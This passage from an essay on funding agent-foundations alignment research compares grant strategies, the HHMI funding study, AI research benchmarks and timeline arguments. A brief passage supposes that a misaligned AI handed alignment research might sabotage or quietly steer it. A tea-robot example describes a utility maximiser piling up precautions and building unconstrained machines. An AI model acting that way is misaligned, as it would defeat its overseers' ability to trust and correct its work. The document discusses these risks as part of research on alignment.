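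If his figures hold for this field, only 5 to 10 per cent of directions are worth anything. A funder who can't tell which, and who backs ten researchers on ten different directions picked at random, would have a 40 to 65 per cent chance of including a good one. If all ten researchers work on the same direction, the chance is only 5 to 10 per cent, which is the arithmetic behind aysja's worry about people thinking alike. Ten people will get further on a direction than one person would, but they can't make a worthless direction good, so concentration makes sense only for someone who can pick directions much better than chance.

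The comparison with venture capital fails after the first round of funding. An investor finds out within a few years which companies have customers, and gives those more money. If the pockets are as opaque as Gietelink Oldenziel says, and some belong to what he calls false prophets, a funder can make the initial grants but can't tell which ones to renew.

The three also discussed what they would do with two full-time staff and $500,000. MacDermott proposed reversing MATS, a programme in which senior alignment researchers mentor newcomers. In Reverse MATS, a newcomer who had read widely about alignment would become research assistant to an established scientist in, say, information theory or complexity science, and together they would look for a connection between that field and alignment. The assistant would mainly prevent avoidable mistakes. For example, a busy professor might design a whole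 programme without realising that an AI need not adopt the goal its training rewards, which anyone who reads the alignment forums knows. Ammann liked the direction but put more weight on workshops and a community of peers. She had seen people become absorbed in the puzzles of agency without connecting them to AI risk.

Gietelink Oldenziel added that ideas, not money, persuade academics. They have to believe that the problem is tractable, interesting, and above all open to the methods they already have. This supports Kwa's position. A control theorist can't tell whether control theory applies to a question until someone has stated it fairly exactly, so a broad range of bets depends on someone first writing the problems down.

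A funder who can't wait for a finished theory needs some other sign of progress. *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?* suggests asking whether a line of research is likely to lead to better ones. The essay reports that Wentworth, when asked whether natural abstraction, the idea behind natural latents, was the right paradigm for alignment, said no. He thought it might produce one that was closer, and guessed that the right one was perhaps three steps away. Logical induction passes a mild version of this test, since Ngo borrowed its market for his theory of coalitions. But people can defend almost any failure as a step towards something better. One commenter argued that individual scientists should mostly ask whether they are getting closer to understanding, but that groups agree on a paradigm when someone solves a problem that everybody could see was unsolved. The commenter's reason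 was that people find it much easier to agree that something doesn't work than to agree on what it is.

Large funders tend to prefer scoped directions. The UK AI Security Institute presents the research areas for its Alignment Project as specific problems and explains why each one matters. One problem is to build benchmarks that measure how well AI systems are trained to do work people can't easily judge, such as giving research advice. AIXI Labs has a grant from the same project, so foundational work can fit such a scheme if researchers can explain its purpose.

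### What biologists did with more freedom

Most of this argument relies on examples of great scientists, but economists have measured what happens when researchers get more freedom. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two ways of funding American biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) appoints people for five years at a time, lets them change projects freely, and tolerates early failure. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) mostly funds projects described in advance, for shorter periods, and is less forgiving at renewal.

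A small example shows why this could matter. Suppose a biologist's usual method yields one good result a year. A new method takes a year to try and has a 20 per cent chance of working, in which case it yields four good results in each later year. If it fails, the biologist goes back to the old method. Over two years, the old method yields 2 results and trying the new one yields an average of 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6, so a biologist on a two-year grant shouldn't try it. Over five years, the figures are 5 and 0.2 × 16 + 0.8 × 4 = 6.4, so the new method is worth trying. But if the funder drops everyone whose new method fails, the 6.4 becomes 3.2 and the biologist should stay with the old method, so a long grant encourages exploration only if the funder also tolerates failure.

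Azoulay and colleagues studied 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed in the mid-1990s. Because HHMI picks people who are already doing well, they compared them with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers, weighted so that their records before the appointments resembled those of the HHMI group. After appointment, the HHMI scientists published 39 per cent more papers than expected from the comparison group, and 96 per cent more papers that ranked among the most cited 1 per cent. They also produced 35 per cent more flops, meaning papers cited less than anything they had written before. The keywords on their papers also changed more, which suggests that they had moved to new subjects.

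Hits increased more than papers did. If a scientist in the comparison group wrote 100 papers, 5 of them hits, an HHMI scientist would have written 139 with about 10 hits, so the share of hits rises from 5 to 7 per cent. The increase in flops is evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that HHMI just spotted rising stars, because one wouldn't expect a rising star to start publishing more failures.

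The study has two main limits. First, HHMI didn't choose its scientists at random, and its judges may have seen promise that a publication record doesn't show. Second, HHMI scientists got a longer horizon, freedom to change course, detailed feedback at review and generous funding all at once, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each contributed. More money alone could produce both more hits and more flops.

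Agent foundations differs from biology in ways that make the result harder to apply. HHMI could pick people with outstanding records because biologists broadly agree on what good biology is. Its scientists could also learn from experiments that an idea had failed, whereas a definition of agency can fail without anyone noticing. Citations are a poor measure of success in a field where a few dozen people read each other's work. The gains also came from rare hits across 73 laboratories, and a field that can pay for ten researchers might get flops without any hits.

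The HHMI scientists were free to choose their questions, but they had to satisfy outside reviewers every five years and published as they went. So the study gives some support to long grants for people instead of projects, but none to the kind of freedom MIRI tried from 2017, when its researchers mostly stopped publishing. Demski's impression that the lack of outside feedback slowed the work is consistent with the study, though neither comes close to a test.

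### AI as a researcher

The dispute took shape when people did all the research. AI systems now do some kinds of research extremely well, namely the scoped kinds.

AI systems are strongest in mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that a model that had already helped solve long-open problems scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. In November 2026 people used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a proof in the proof-checking language Lean that came via Anthropic's Claude. People had already stated both the FrontierMath problems and the Riemann hypothesis exactly.

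AI is also good at designing experiments when a score can be used to compare results. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models and 24 human experts the same eight problems in AI research, such as choosing data to train a model on. They proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI system wrote all the code so that programming skill wouldn't affect the comparison. Each attempt had 40 hours on one high-end processor. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached equivalent scores 2.3 times as fast as the best human attempt (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems that give quick feedback and are easy to verify, and point out that this may overstate progress on research in general.

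Some alignment problems have this form. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI systems invent training methods to reduce ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, such as deception and flattery. The best methods reduced the failures significantly while largely preserving the models' abilities.

AI agents do much worse when they have to decide what is worth doing. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took two unpublished papers and had their authors write down the main research questions. AI agents then got six days and thousands of dollars to answer them, and the original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both outright. The agents had proposed some directions that the reviewers found impressive, but soon dropped them because of tests on poor or invented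 data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never really changed course again. Their own automatic reviews found many of the faults that the reviewers later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats. They finished with more than half of one budget unspent.

Two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had done the work, and may have preferred their own approach. A reader also pointed out that the failures could come from the software that plans an agent's time rather than from the model, and planning software may be quicker to improve. Still, it is striking that agents with freedom, money and time became more cautious, while the HHMI biologists seem to have taken more risks.

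*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested judgement on its own. An AI model wrote proposals for AI safety experiments, and experienced researchers scored each one from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points. Another researcher's scores would favour the same proposal an estimated 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose that proposal 60 per cent of the time, and almost all the others were statistically hard to distinguish from chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance even though they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, so general ability doesn't seem to guarantee this kind of judgement.

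Fable 5 did better, at 69 per cent, on the 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions. That would leave only about four right answers on the 18 pairs whose proposals addressed the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that on such pairs models give too much weight to how closely a proposal answers the question. But with so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points. A LessWrong commenter on *TASTE* also doubted that the people or the models had enough resources to reach a considered opinion.

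Before the discussions, and without selecting for confidence, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53 per cent of the time. Some of the disagreement arose because the proposals were similar, and some because people misread them. But if experienced researchers can barely agree about ordinary empirical proposals, a committee that picks three directions for agent foundations will not do much better than chance, which is a reason to support a wider range of directions. Agreement rose to 68 per cent after discussion and when only confident judgments were counted, so a committee that argues before it votes may do better than one that adds up scores.

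Models might learn this kind of judgement from examples. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) describes models trained on scientists' ratings of research ideas. The biology model matched scientists' ratings of which idea was more novel 69 per cent of the time, and of which was more feasible 62 per cent of the time, while human reviewers agreed with each other about 61 per cent of the time. Such training needs many ratings from experts, and agent foundations has few experts. A model trained on their ratings would also learn their fashions along with their insight.

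If AI systems can easily settle exact conjectures, the main shortage is of definitions worth proving theorems about. This supports the open-ended side's view of how people should spend their time, since no test yet guides the search for definitions. It also supports Kwa's view of what they should produce, because a theorem-prover can't work on a vague interest in agency. *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026), a project that Ngo mentored, shows how the two can be combined. It starts from the informal idea that people sabotage themselves, treats a person's present and future selves as players in a game, and changes a standard rule for when a strategy is stable so that the selves can get stuck in an outcome that is bad for all of them. AI helped substantially in developing the mathematics.

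When proofs are easy to produce, researchers can easily end up with hundreds of correct theorems about a useless definition, but they can also find out more easily that it is useless. Matolcsi's example of an agent that keeps touching a hot stove revealed a weakness in a definition of good learning, and it took a person who knew the theory well to think of it. An AI system that searched for such examples would give theorists something like the quick feedback that biologists get from a failed experiment. That is a guess, and nobody has shown that it works for agency.

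### Unfinished theories and short deadlines

MIRI's leaders gave up on agent foundations largely because they expected powerful AI before the research could become useful. Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that an agenda that would take humans decades is still worth starting, because people could use even a hopelessly incomplete theory to direct an AI's research. Shortly before AI becomes powerful enough to be dangerous, it may be able to do alignment research, but people can direct it only towards lines of research that they already partly understand. If nobody has developed those lines, people must rely on the AI's own judgement about what is promising. Nesov thinks this applies especially to agent foundations and decision theory, whereas work on interpreting or controlling today's models may be useful soon anyway.

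The TASTE results strengthen this argument's case for human judgement about what to pursue, which matters more if AIs have little judgement of their own. The test by Kirgis and colleagues weakens its claim that AIs could finish a half-formed theory, because an AI that abandons its best ideas within a day may not be able to do so.

Charbel-Raphaël, another commenter, agreed that a half-finished paper on decision theory is better than nothing but thought that short timelines still cut the value of such work by about a factor of ten. He argued that it takes time away from work on current systems or policy, and that handing an AI a wrong theory could entrench the mistake. He also suspected that theorists like the argument because it gives them a reason to continue their work.

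His factor of ten doesn't settle the question by itself. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends weighing both how likely each timeline is and how much one's work would achieve in it. Suppose foundational work is worth 10 units if powerful AI comes late and 1 if it comes soon, while empirical work is worth 4 either way. At even odds, foundational work is worth 5.5 on average, so it is the better choice. Empirical work becomes better once the chance that AI comes soon is above two in three. But the 4 is invented, and with 6 instead, empirical work would already be better at even odds. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how valuable the two kinds of work are rather than about timelines.

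Nikola Jurkovic accepted Nesov's argument but noted that an AI workforce will pursue a direction only if whoever controls it, probably the leaders of AI companies, thinks the direction worthwhile. He concluded that researchers should work on their credibility and on a widely accepted account of why their theory would help. Wentworth disagreed, because he expected several companies to go on selling access to models close to the best. Outsiders could then direct their own AI researchers, and he thought they should learn to do this well. Lucas Teixeira replied that the companies would keep most of their computing power for themselves, and that what matters is whether alignment research keeps pace with the companies' own research. Thane Ruthenis added that if progress speeds up enough, a model 90 days behind the best could be hopelessly out of date. So far Wentworth has been right about access,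 at least for small projects like the one on intrapersonal games.

Other replies asked whether anyone could trust the AI that takes over the research. If it is already misaligned, it may sabotage or quietly steer the work. One commenter concluded that the most valuable thing to prepare is a way to verify an approach, so that people can check the AI's results.

Nesov's argument therefore supports long-horizon work that gets written down. A group whose knowledge is mostly in its members' heads, like Gietelink Oldenziel's opaque pockets, leaves an AI very little to continue. A list of failed definitions, with the reason for each failure, would be far more useful, even if the group never got near a theory.

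### A year spent on limited goals

Kwa's example of a limited goal shows how much the approaches would differ in practice. A person asked for a cup of tea makes it and stops. Suppose a robot has a utility of 1 if there is a cup of tea on the table at four o'clock and 0 if there isn't. Making one cup gives it a 99 per cent chance of success. A second cup in reserve raises that to 99.9 per cent, and a guard on the door adds a little more. The robot's utility can never go above 1, but each precaution raises its expected utility, so it has no reason to stop. The vague question is what the person's goal has that the robot's lacks.

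A researcher in aysja's open-ended environment might spend the spring collecting examples of things that stop when they have done enough: people making tea, builders who fulfill the contract and go home, and the tissue in Levin's tadpoles that moves until the face is roughly normal. By summer, the researcher might suspect that the limit comes from outside the goal. A person stops making tea because they have other things to do, so one desire restrains another. The question would then be how parts of an agent restrain each other, which is part of Ngo's subject. By December, the researcher might have a new and better question, or an essay that nobody can check.

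Someone following Ngo's advice would treat the tea example as an anomaly in expected utility theory and look for a theory in which stopping is normal. His goal-models are a candidate, since an agent that steers towards a target has nothing left to correct once it arrives. The researcher would spend the year finding out whether the same theory explains other anomalies, such as habits and self-deception, and might well finish without a design for a robot that stops.

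A researcher working as Wyeth suggests would start in January with tests taken from safety. The agent must do its task, must not use a lot of resources to make success very slightly more certain, and must not build another machine that lacks these limits. The obvious first attempt, an agent that accepts any plan with at least a 95 per cent chance of success, fails the third test. If the task is to make tea, building a tea-making machine without these limits also meets the threshold, and the agent has no reason to prefer using a kettle.

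The next attempt might use the method Demski and Garrabrant describe, which is to choose at random from the best-scoring tenth of a list of ordinary plans. If 1 plan in 10,000 on the list is disastrous, then at most 1 in 1,000 of the best tenth is. That risk may be acceptable for a single cup of tea, but over 1,000 separate decisions the chance of at least one disaster could be as high as 63 per cent. By December the researcher might have a definition that passes every test, a proof that no definition can, or a list of failures like these two. Even a definition that passes every test could permit something nobody thought to forbid, because the tests themselves may be wrong.

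Under the plan for many bets, a control theorist, an economist who studies contracts and a biologist would each try to define agency, with help from an assistant who knows the alignment literature. If two of them reached equivalent definitions from different directions, the agreement would be better evidence than either definition alone, as it was when researchers defined computation in the 1930s.

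AI would shorten some of these years much more than others. If the three tests were stated exactly, current systems could probably work through many candidate definitions in a few weeks and prove where each one fails. The systems would be much less help in noticing that the tea-maker stops because there are other things to do. The researcher with the tests would then have most of the year left to find out whether the tests were the right ones, which would require watching people make tea.
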